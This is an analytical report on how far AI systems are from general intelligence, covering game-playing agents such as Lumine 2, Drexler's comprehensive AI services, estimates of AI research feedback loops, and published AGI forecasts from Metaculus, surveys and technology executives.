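Suppose people need 40 actions to cross a maze with unknown rules. A system that learns only by trial and error in the real game might need 200 and score 4%. Another system might use 20 actions to discover the rules, search for a route in its own copy of the game, and then follow that route in 15 actions. It would need 35 actions in total and score 100%. If its copy is wrong, the route fails in the real game, and the system learns which rule to correct.

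*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, 2026) describes a related method for board and card games. A language model turns information about the game into a program, and a conventional planning algorithm uses that program to search for good moves. The team tested the method on ten games, including four invented for the study. Half of the ten hid some information from the players. The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing on its own in nine of the ten games.

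These systems weaken one step in Togelius's argument. He and his colleagues say that planners need a simulation that most games don't supply, and that coding is a separate, well-behaved game. But a model that codes well may be able to write the missing simulation. Its programming skill could then help it play other games, at least those simple enough to describe in a short program, such as a puzzle on a grid. For a crowded city in a modern video game, an agent would have to program something simpler than a full copy of the city.

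In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four Google DeepMind agents into a newly generated world in *Minecraft*, a game about gathering materials and building in an open world. They told the agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the nearest thing the game has to an ending. Each agent controlled its player by writing programs with Mineflayer, an existing library for *Minecraft* bots. Nobody assigned roles, and the researchers didn't intervene. The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

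The agents had iron tools within 14 minutes and reached the dragon's dimension after 13 and a half hours. They spent almost all of the second half of the run destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon and then killing it. They shared what they learned and recovered each other's belongings, so they evidently kept a plan going for more than a day. Faldor and colleagues present this as relevant to long software projects, which is reasonable because much of the work was writing and debugging code.

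The run is weaker evidence about the agents' ability to learn something new. *Minecraft* is one of the most thoroughly documented games, and any large language model's training data includes instructions for reaching and killing the dragon. The agents also played on the Easy setting, and the library meant they didn't have to interpret the screen or press keys. They did have to learn how to make their own programs work in this particular world, and their 605 deaths suggest that they often learned this slowly.

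### Games that don't wait

ARC-AGI-3 and AI GameStore both let a model think while the game stands still. An enthusiast who got GPT-6 Astra to complete *Portal* also paused the game whenever the model was thinking. *Portal* is a 2007 puzzle game in which the player creates linked openings in walls and floors. The run shows that a general-purpose model can complete a commercial three-dimensional game, which would have seemed unlikely from models' results in AI GameStore. But pausing makes the rooms that need good timing much easier, and walkthroughs for every room have been online for years, so the run can't show how much of the solution Astra worked out for itself.

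*AutoPILOT* (2026) measures how much pausing helps by comparing the same models with the clock stopped and running, on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. It uses two harnesses, an existing one called VISTA and AutoPILOT. With AutoPILOT, the model writes small programs during the game that carry out a whole plan, so the player keeps moving while the model thinks about what to do next.

| Model and harness | Game paused | Real time |
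|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with VISTA | 84.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |

When the game runs in real time instead of pausing for the model, GPT-6.1 Sol loses half of its successes with VISTA but very few with AutoPILOT. AutoPILOT also raises Claude Opus 5.5's real-time completion rate from 41.2% to 67.6%. A failure in real time may therefore show only that the model responds slowly, and a harness can compensate for much of that. These tasks are short, though, and a small program that steers around obstacles for ten seconds may be easier to write than one for a game where the situation keeps changing in new ways.

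Other developers train a model to play directly from the screen. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, combines an earlier game-playing agent with the reasoning of a Gemini language model. According to Popular Science, it can play three-dimensional games that it didn't train on, and DeepMind regards it as a step towards learning games more as people do. *NitroGen* describes a model that learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. After fine-tuning (further training) on games it hadn't seen, its results were up to 52% better than those of a model trained from scratch. This improvement is useful to developers, but it depends on engineers retraining the model, whereas a person can learn a new game by playing it.

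### Lumine 2

The most impressive player of this kind appeared in December 2026. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built and released for anyone to use. It takes screen images as input, produces keyboard and mouse actions, and plays in real time on a single powerful home graphics card that also runs the game. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the agent's predecessor learned from 2,400 hours of play and could complete missions lasting hours. Lumine 2 learned from over 10,000 hours across 134 games.

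The AI agent Lumine 2 finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and that of *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reports that the average player takes 27.3 hours on the *Cyberpunk 2077* story. Players are usually new to the game, whereas Lumine 2 had a lot of preparation, so these times don't show which learns faster.

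The results on unseen material are more relevant. Lumine 2 completed the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, an expansion of *Cyberpunk 2077* that was absent from its training data. The missions and places were new, but an expansion keeps the controls, menus and most of the rules of the original game. Lumine 2 also made hours of progress in games it had never seen, such as *Honkai: Star Rail* and *Phantom Blade Zero*. According to Faisal, 14 of the 35 games were unseen.

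Making hours of progress in an unseen game would have been remarkable a year earlier, but it falls short of winning, and its value depends on the game. Modern blockbusters tend to mark where to go next and explain each new control when the player needs it. An agent that follows markers, fights competently and reads instructions can get far in many of them without understanding much about any one. Faisal also notes that the published material omits success rates for individual games and how often the agent had to retry, and that nobody outside the team has reproduced the results.

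The agent's performance also varies by game, and it sometimes plays rather clumsily, according to Kaneko (2026) in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*, a report for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON. A summary of that report by HeadTopics describes tests of five skills: close combat, shooting, using menus, navigation and driving. The first large stage of training improved all five. A later stage improved most tasks further but made shooting worse.

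Zou finds that the recurring failures involve memory and learning from earlier events in the game, and that controlling the player's movements is no longer the main obstacle. These failures are unsurprising given that Lumine 2 keeps only the last 24 seconds of play as images and a record of its own earlier reasoning, which covers several minutes and, according to HeadTopics, holds no more than 15 entries. By the tenth hour of play, the agent therefore has no record of its own from the second hour.

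Lumine 2 can still finish a 24-hour story because the game stores much of the information it needs, such as which missions are complete, what the character is carrying and where to go next, and shows it on the screen. But if the agent learns in the second hour that a certain enemy is vulnerable to fire, and the game doesn't record this, the agent has to discover it again. A long run is therefore good evidence of broad skill but hardly any evidence of learning over a long period.

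### Learning speed and final skill

Suppose a trained agent and a person both start a new game, and we score each from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

| Hours played | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 10 | 61 | 45 |
| 20 | 62 | 80 |

After 10 hours the agent is well ahead, and one could truthfully report that it beats people at a game it had never seen before. But over 20 hours it gains only 2 points, while the person gains 70. The agent's skill comes from its training. That skill may be all a company needs to test a new game for faults. In a job whose habits and exceptions nobody has recorded, how fast the agent learns matters more than how well it performs at the start.

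People bring skill from elsewhere too. The participants in AI GameStore were 39 years old on average and had spent their lives handling objects, and probably many hours playing games. Togelius and his colleagues treat this experience as the main human advantage. Lumine 2's 10,000 hours of training would take a person about nine years at three hours a day, and some enthusiasts have played for longer. The person in the table may not, therefore, learn from less experience overall. A fairer comparison would start when the person and the AI first meet the new game, and count what each gains from there.

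On that basis, Togelius's broadest claim is out of date. Models are no longer almost certain to fail at an unfamiliar game. On the short puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, the best system, with a harness that suits it, learns about as efficiently as people do, measured in actions. The argument that programming is just another well-behaved game is also somewhat weaker, because agents now play other games by programming.

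Nobody has shown a system that passes his proposed test, which is to win most of the top 100 games without having trained on them, in the playing time that a person needs. The closest results each meet only part of the requirement. Astra's scores come from small games that don't advance until it acts, the *Minecraft* team played a famous game through a programming library, and Lumine 2 plays large unseen games in real time but doesn't finish them. The part of the claim about accumulating knowledge over tens of hours has held up best, and the Lumine team's diagnosis supports it.

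A fairly simple experiment could measure this directly. Researchers would have two copies of the system each spend 40 hours playing a long game released after the system's training ended. One copy would keep its notes and memory throughout. The researchers would erase the other's every two hours but leave its saved game, so it would keep its equipment and its place in the story. Both copies would then play the same new section. If they did equally well, the first copy would have gained nothing from its experience beyond what was in its saved game. A group of people playing for the same 40 hours would show how much there was to learn.

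## Whether research ability can be separated from general ability

Anyone who can do original physics can also learn a new job, follow a conversation about a stranger's family and pick up the rules of a board game, but "good enough" AGI for research would be able to do the physics without having these other abilities. Some critics think no machine could do original research without first becoming generally intelligent. Others accept that one could, but expect the missing abilities to follow soon, because a machine good at AI research would invent better ways for machines to learn.

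### The argument from open-ended problems

One common argument that research needs general intelligence is based on human evolution. Human brains evolved without selection for skill in astrophysics or category theory, yet they can do all the sciences. This suggests that the sciences draw on a single underlying ability, which a machine would also need to match good scientists across all their work in a hard field. Supporters of the argument may grant that engineers could in principle build a narrow system with the same skill, but they expect engineers to find the general method first, as evolution did.

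People use general intelligence to do research, but that doesn't show that research requires it. They also use it to play chess, and Deep Blue beat the world champion without it. Research differs from chess, though, because the problem keeps changing. Someone studying a battery material may start with chemistry, come to suspect that an instrument is faulty, and end up negotiating for time on a better one, and nobody could have listed those problems in advance and trained a system on each.

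*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an online essay, defends a much stronger claim, that general intelligence is binary. The essay compares it to Turing-completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that any computer could carry out. Any other set is incomplete, though a small addition can be enough to complete it. On this view, a general mind can build a model of anything it meets, from particles to markets to the plot of a novel, whereas a system without general intelligence can only fill in models of types it already has.

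A system with enough ready-made procedures may look general. If you tell a language model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 plus vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the word. The essay's author thinks the model has a procedure for sums with a blank for the variable's name, and that it handles physics and philosophy the same way, with more abstract procedures that have more blanks. It would fail on a problem that required a new procedure, and original research involves many such problems. The author concludes that research assistants short of AGI "won't generate useful results".

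The comparison with Turing-completeness doesn't show that a general system can do research, since an ordinary laptop with enough memory is also Turing-complete and does no research. The author accepts that general minds can differ greatly in working memory and in how well they direct their own reasoning. So even if there is a sharp line between general and non-general systems, crossing it doesn't make a system a good researcher, and a system that hasn't crossed it might still do much of the work.

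### Research as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known account of how machines could automate research without any one of them being general. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI systems as providers of services, such as translating a document or recognising an image. It treats developing a new AI system as a bundle of services too, including interpreting what the client wants, suggesting designs, building and testing them, and monitoring the result.

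His argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service questions the doctors, another proposes a design, and others train the program, test it and collect complaints. The finished program only reads scans. If the hospital later wants help with its rota, the same services can build a program for that too. The collection is general because it can produce whatever ability somebody asks for, even though each part is specialised. Drexler calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. In a workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) said that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general"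 in AGI.

He also separates learning from competence. A translation program doesn't have to learn while it translates, because its developers can gather the experience of every copy and release a better version. Self-driving cars, in his example, can pool millions of miles of driving a day. This partly answers the worry that systems can't remember what happened last week, since next month's version may include the lesson. But it only works for lessons that many copies need, and developers won't retrain a model because one laboratory's instrument reads high on warm days.

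The first step of Drexler's argument assumes that AI can automate all human tasks. Systems that can do so would together have every ability that people have. The argument therefore shows that no single agent needs general ability, but leaves open whether research requires it. However, Drexler expected fundamental innovations, and the choice of what to search for, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". Until that changes, his model describes something close to good enough AGI, with machines doing most of the tasks and people supplying the insight.

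A more modest reply to the critics is that a superhuman programmer would be a fairly narrow system but would still speed up AI research, much of which consists of writing and running code. Critics answer that a truly competent programmer would already need general intelligence. Their opponents point out that language models can discuss law, history and chemistry, which is a wider range of subjects than AI research requires. The two sides mean different things by "general". Today's models cover more subjects than any researcher, but the critics mean the ability to acquire a skill that nobody has had before, and the models' record on that is much more mixed.

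### What the record bears out

AI models have solved two open Erdős problems, and METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, largely because researchers used models as assistants. Unless today's models are already AGI, the prediction that systems short of AGI would be useless for research looks wrong.

A defender of the binary view could reply that the models are already general. The essay allows for a "weak" AGI, in which the general component exists but rarely controls what the system does, and its author warns that outsiders might see such a system and not recognise it. This allowance makes the theory nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can decide whether a model is general after seeing whether it does useful research.

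Signs of generality have appeared at different times, which suggests that it isn't a single property that arrives all at once. GPT-6 Astra, with a suitable harness, learns unfamiliar puzzles about as efficiently as people do, while agents given a week for an open-ended research question couldn't recognise that their study needed a new design. The comparison is loose because the models differ. The change has also been gradual where anyone has tracked it. OpenAI's pretraining researchers remember getting none of the central ideas for Astra from the company's coding agent, but a few of those for the next model.

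The milder claim, that nobody can automate *all* of a scientist's work without general intelligence, has no counterexample so far. In every major result described above, people chose the question or decided what would count as an answer. Drexler also expected this in the early stages, so he and the critics disagree about what comes next. He predicts that machines will take over the remaining tasks one by one, while the critics expect people to keep those tasks until a general system takes over all of them.

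Drexler was wrong about the form of the technology. He described services that combine many more specialised ones, but companies now use one large model for translation, programming and proofs. The way the work is organised is closer to his description, as when copies of one model divided up the task of porting Bun. But copies have the same weaknesses, whereas separately built specialised systems could compensate for one another's.

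Research ability is partly separable from general ability. Machines can do a great deal of research despite large gaps in their other abilities, but they are worst at the part of research that most resembles general intelligence.

### From better research to missing abilities

Suppose that a company's system does AI research well but still can't learn a new job over a month. The company could assign thousands of copies to that very problem. Those who expect this to work have in mind a chain of causes:

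1. The copies add research labour, so the company tries more ideas.
2. Some of the ideas are better learning methods.
3. Models trained with those methods acquire new skills from less data, including skills for which little data exists.
4. The improved models do better research, and the process repeats.

If every step in this argument holds, partly general AI will make itself fully general. The company never has to work on hearing, memory or tact directly, because its machines will work out how to learn them.

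Turning research labour into new methods depends on experiments, and data on how well extra thinking can replace computing power for experiments are inconclusive. Easy discoveries may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Cunningham and Shetty build the model to measure agents' contributions, in response to observers who say that agents only pick the low-hanging fruit. A robot with a short arm quickly clears the lower branches and then adds little, even if the farmer buys more robots like it.

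METR has tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people had already found the easy improvements. In total, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed, which METR estimates would cost about $2,500. METR gave six AI models an advanced version of the program from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. But at the human rate, $10,000 buys about 4% of extra speed, so an agent as cost-effective as a person would also have made a small contribution. METR regards its estimate of the human cost as very uncertain. The contributors it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a cheap agent could take over that kind of work.

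Better methods may in turn need more computing before they produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the computing available for training:

AI ability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Real progress is presumably less rigid, but there is evidence that past improvements in methods helped large training runs more than small ones.

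### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how strong the whole loop is. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if a company stopped adding people and chips, a condition they call self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on three quantities:

Strength of the loop = return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better methods on AI ability

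Each improvement in AI leads to a larger one if the result is above 1 and to a smaller one if it is below 1. In the second case, progress slows down again unless something else keeps growing.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They measure methods by algorithmic efficiency, which triples when a developer needs only a third as much computing power to train an equally capable model.

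| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year |
| Effect of better methods on AI ability | 6.5 | Doubling the effective computing adds about 4.5 points to the index |
| Effect of AI ability on research effort | unknown | Almost no direct evidence |

For the loop to reach 1, the unknown quantity must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that one extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would have reached 1 if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

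Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, and studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087), which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

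A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. With these figures, the loop's strength is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.57, so an improvement of one point leads to a further 0.57, then 0.32, and so on, for a total approaching 2.3. If the figures stayed constant, progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as with people and chips alone, though the company would still need to keep adding both.

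The conclusion is also sensitive to its inputs. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5 times a year for small training runs to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. The next table applies the formula to these alternatives, with the other inputs unchanged.

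| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per point | Loop strength if AI makes staff 4 times as productive | Loop strength if 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 42% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3 times | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress and the staff's own estimate of their productivity, the loop already sustains itself. That combination is unlikely, but both estimates are published. The result also depends on the assumption that the gain is spread evenly over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the latest eight points, each would be worth about 17%, just above the threshold. Two researchers who worked on the paper, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They regard the effect of AI ability on the pace of research as the most uncertain link, and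 they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Gains that stay narrow

Even a feedback loop well above 1 might not give AI the abilities it lacks, because the loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms and so feeds back into the loop, from broad ability, which affects the rest of the economy but does not feed back. Whether broad ability also accelerates depends on how much of each improvement in methods carries over to it, and on whether that share shrinks over time.

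Suppose that the first tenfold improvement in methods adds 10 points to a model's score at optimising code and 5 to its score at learning a new job. The next adds 10 and 2, and the one after that 10 and 1. A company could pass through these stages faster and faster and still have a system that can't learn a job. Its published index of benchmark scores might rise impressively throughout, since benchmarks mostly contain tasks that software can score. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow ability is more likely than broad ability to accelerate in the near term. They add that a narrow system optimising for better scores might happen to find a method that lets models keep learning after their release, and that this single discovery could turn narrow progress into broad progress.

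*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason to expect gains to stay narrow. Reed argues that most skills take practice, and that AI companies have no way to let their models practise most of them. The internet contains the code that programmers wrote, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed writes that "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no archive records, step by step, how people negotiated an investment in a young company.

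Reed thinks learning from less data won't solve this, since a model that needs a thousandth of the data still learns nothing if there is none. He also doubts that companies can simulate the missing experience. Researchers shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated negotiation resembled a real one, and some of the information doesn't exist until real customers make choices. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about markets. Reed therefore expects general skill to come from slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy, or from companies that recreate parts of that economy themselves.

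This is a persuasive reason to doubt that a sealed data centre could soon produce a machine able to run a large company, since such a machine would need knowledge that only experience provides. But good enough AGI lacks something more basic, the ability to gain that knowledge on the job. A new nurse also starts without data about the ward, but she can learn from it once she is there. That ability might improve in one setting and carry over to another. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzles are modest evidence that a model can get better at learning things it hasn't practised.

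Reed responds that he doubts anyone could tell a good method of continual learning from a bad one without trying it on a varied set of real problems. A reader of his essay replies that wide generalisation might appear suddenly once training passes some threshold, and that companies will sell AI anyway to the industries where it is easiest to use, which brings in data. An AI company is also a workplace with unwritten habits, so it could place new agents in its own teams and compare learning methods by how much each agent improved. Reed already treats coding as an exception because Anthropic is its own customer.

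One company's offices don't contain the variety of the whole economy, though, so a method that worked there might fail on a hospital ward. Observing a month of learning also takes a month. A company can test a thousand methods at once, but if each round of improvement builds on the last, ten rounds take at least ten months, however many researchers it runs.

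## Whether partial generality is the realistic near-term target

If nobody soon finds a way for machines to learn a job over months, the next AI systems will be only partly general, whatever their makers intend. People who agree on this prediction often disagree about whether companies should aim for such systems or treat them as a stage to get past.

### How far the date moves with the definition

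Published dates for advanced AI range from 2028 to 2116. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its research intern, set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since a company may hurry its staff by setting a date it will probably miss. The AI Futures Project makes forecasts, but METR found that changing one parameter in the project's model moves the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

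In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for "general" AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) about a higher standard, a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues also report a survey of AI researchers that used two other definitions: machines that outperform people at every task, and the full automation of labour.

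| Milestone | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's target | March 2028 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project's model | 2028 to 2049 |
| "General" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Better than people at every task | Survey of AI researchers | 2047 |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
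| Full automation of labour | Survey of AI researchers | 2116 |

The institute's years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, the headline year, and an even chance some time after that.

Most rows also come from different people, so the table mixes disagreement about definitions with disagreement about AI. The survey comes closer to isolating the effect of the definition, because members of the same profession answered both questions. Their answers were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, but jobs consist of tasks, and it is hard to believe that machines could outdo everybody at every task for 69 years before taking over the last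 jobs. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of the same definition can shift the median by 10 to 15 years, and that a survey one year earlier had put full automation in 2164.

Metaculus forecasts for the two definitions are only about four years apart, and Cotra's guess of around 2030 for parity in AI research falls between them. Better definitions wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

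The most surprising dates are at the top of the table. OpenAI hopes to automate its own researchers five months before the Metaculus forecasters expect a "weakly general" system, even though such a system needs only abilities that most graduates have. The tests behind the Metaculus date partly explain this order.

### Four tests and a neglected game

The weaker question comes from a Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It requires a single system to do four things:

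1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone doesn't settle it.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
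4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges deliberately ask hard questions. The system must also answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a model car from instructions. Matuschak reproduces a condition, shared by both questions, that the system be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in the game. A developer can't meet this condition by combining four specialised programs.

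A system passes such a bundle only once it has passed every test in it. If a system has an even chance of passing each of four tests by a given date, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all four by then is 1 in 16. Abilities tend to improve together, so the real chance is higher, but it can't exceed the lowest chance for any single test.

By early 2026, AI had met every requirement except the video game, according to a count by Ethan Mollick relayed in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the exam. The question requires a single model to pass every test, though a newer model could presumably repeat all three results. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had expected the Turing test to be the hardest because it was the only one with an opponent. If Mollick's count is right,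 AI passed it while the requirement for an old video game remained unmet.

Companies have little reason to pass this test. Suppose the best models could already explore all 24 rooms if somebody set up the test properly, but there is only a 30% chance each year that somebody does. The median wait is then 1.9 years, and it is still 1.9 years after a year in which nobody tries. The forecast date therefore slips by a year for every year without an attempt, however fast models improve.

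The forecasts have slipped in much this way. In about October 2025, the median on Anthony's question was 17 October 2027. By about March 2026, Metaculus showed 11 April 2028, and in July it showed 23 August 2028. Each time, the median put the system roughly two years away. An earlier Metaculus median, 18 October 2025, has already passed. That was the median when someone opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. A trader there bet against reaching it by then, citing the game and the requirement for a unified system. Neglect could explain the slippage, but forecasters may also have come to doubt the models.

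The date for the stronger question has moved much less. An earlier Metaculus forecast had a median of July 2032, three months earlier than the latest median, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from November 2027 to December 2041. The stronger question is also easier to resolve if nobody runs its tests. According to a copy of the rules on Manifold, it can resolve through a public demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. A company could therefore settle it without publicly demonstrating that its system can build the model car.

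A system can also pass a bundle of tests before it is general. The forum post *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* describes a hypothetical in which somebody fine-tunes GPT-5 on exam mathematics, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one unified network that passes those tests and may be worse at everything else. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the similar possibility that a rigid model that can't create new abilities for itself might pass the harder bundle. Traders in that market put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but there were only a handful of them, so the figure is little better than anecdotal evidence.

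None of the eight tests measures learning a job over a month, and only the neglected game requires much learning. A system could do most of a laboratory's research for years before anyone got it through the game's 24 rooms. It could also finish the game and be useless for research. The 2028 date is therefore poor evidence about when good enough AGI will arrive.

### Brockman's floor and Huang's profits

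Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, said in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, R&D World reports. He expects AGI within a couple of years, uneven in ability but at least able to do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer.

The floor makes this a much bolder prediction than partial generality. In the invented profile from the start of this report, the system scored −3 at learning a new job and well above average at programming. Raising the −3 to 0 alone lowers the jaggedness index from 2.2 to 1.4. The system is still very uneven, but it is no longer worse than ordinary adults at anything on the list. Brockman's AGI would be jagged in this sense, very strong at some tasks and not very weak at any, so it would come close to full generality for computer work.

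OpenAI's figures are the best reason to doubt that the floor is near. A floor should show up as reliability on short tasks, yet the 80% horizon implied by the company's research records rose only from 13 to 17 minutes between March and October 2026. Brockman also says that new releases went from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. If those shares measure working time, a person still does a fifth of the work, and Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to five times, up from 1.25 times before.

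Brockman wants one model for everything, a single AI layer that OpenAI can adapt to particular uses with very little added on top. OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, because Sora used a different technology and competed for scarce computing power. Brockman's company sells the AI layer, so he stands to gain from both the forecast and the goal.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. By his definition, an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars counts as AGI. R&D World reports that he then put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. This concession matters more than his claim, because building a company takes years of accumulated judgement, which partly general systems lack.

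On a later earnings call, Huang said that AI had achieved AGI "for many tasks", which amounts to partial generality, and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He would rather ask whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens", the pieces of text that models process and customers pay for. That test suits his company, which makes the chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* agrees that AGI has become nearly useless as a measure, but objects that scams are profitable too. A company can also profit for a while by replacing its staff with an AI that is 30% as good at 10% of the price. That AI delivers three times as much per dollar, but in work such as writing legal opinions, greater quantity doesn't make up for poor quality.

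### Masad's functional AGI

Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, gives the clearest forecast of partial generality. In Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*, he predicts that AI will get very good at tasks that are well represented in its training data and at tasks it can practise automatically, such as games, formal mathematics and running code. He expects this to produce a "functional AGI" that does many of today's jobs. He calls it functional because it is "fundamentally not general", and he expects that it won't learn efficiently enough to succeed in a truly new environment without explicit feedback.

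Masad thinks people will keep the work of having new ideas and understanding what others want. He says that if he could hire a remote worker made of software, he would create a hundred of them and carry out all his ideas. This also describes Replit's ideal customer, and his interviewer, David Cahn, had invested in the company. Masad's commercial interest is also a reason for caution about his shorter-term forecasts. In *AI coding startup Replit CEO says companies soon won’t need software developers*, the Semafor reporter Rachyl Jones (2025) quotes him as saying that many companies might be months away from doing without an engineering team. The company that He and colleagues studied still depended on its engineers 11 months later, though Masad mainly had small start-ups in mind.

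GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 has since weakened one part of his account. His distinction is easier to defend for environments that take weeks to understand.

Other technology executives expect something similar but describe it differently. Adam D'Angelo, who founded the question-and-answer site Quora, thinks AI is five years from automating remote work, according to the notes to a16z's *Amjad Masad & Adam D'Angelo*. Masad told Sequoia that he also expects AI to reach the level of a remote worker. The a16z notes present the two men as disagreeing about almost everything, with Masad believing that the industry is brute-forcing intelligence without understanding it. Their disagreement is more about whether such a worker should be called general than about what it could do.

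Masad has mixed feelings about his own forecast. The notes to a16z's *Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad* include the question of whether "good enough" AI could block progress towards real general intelligence. (Andreessen, whose venture capital firm produces the podcast, is an investor in Replit.) Fuller notes on the episode give the reason, which is that companies have less incentive to look for anything better if functional AGI can automate most economically useful tasks. The real test of AGI, according to these notes, should be how efficiently a system keeps learning and acquires new kinds of reasoning.

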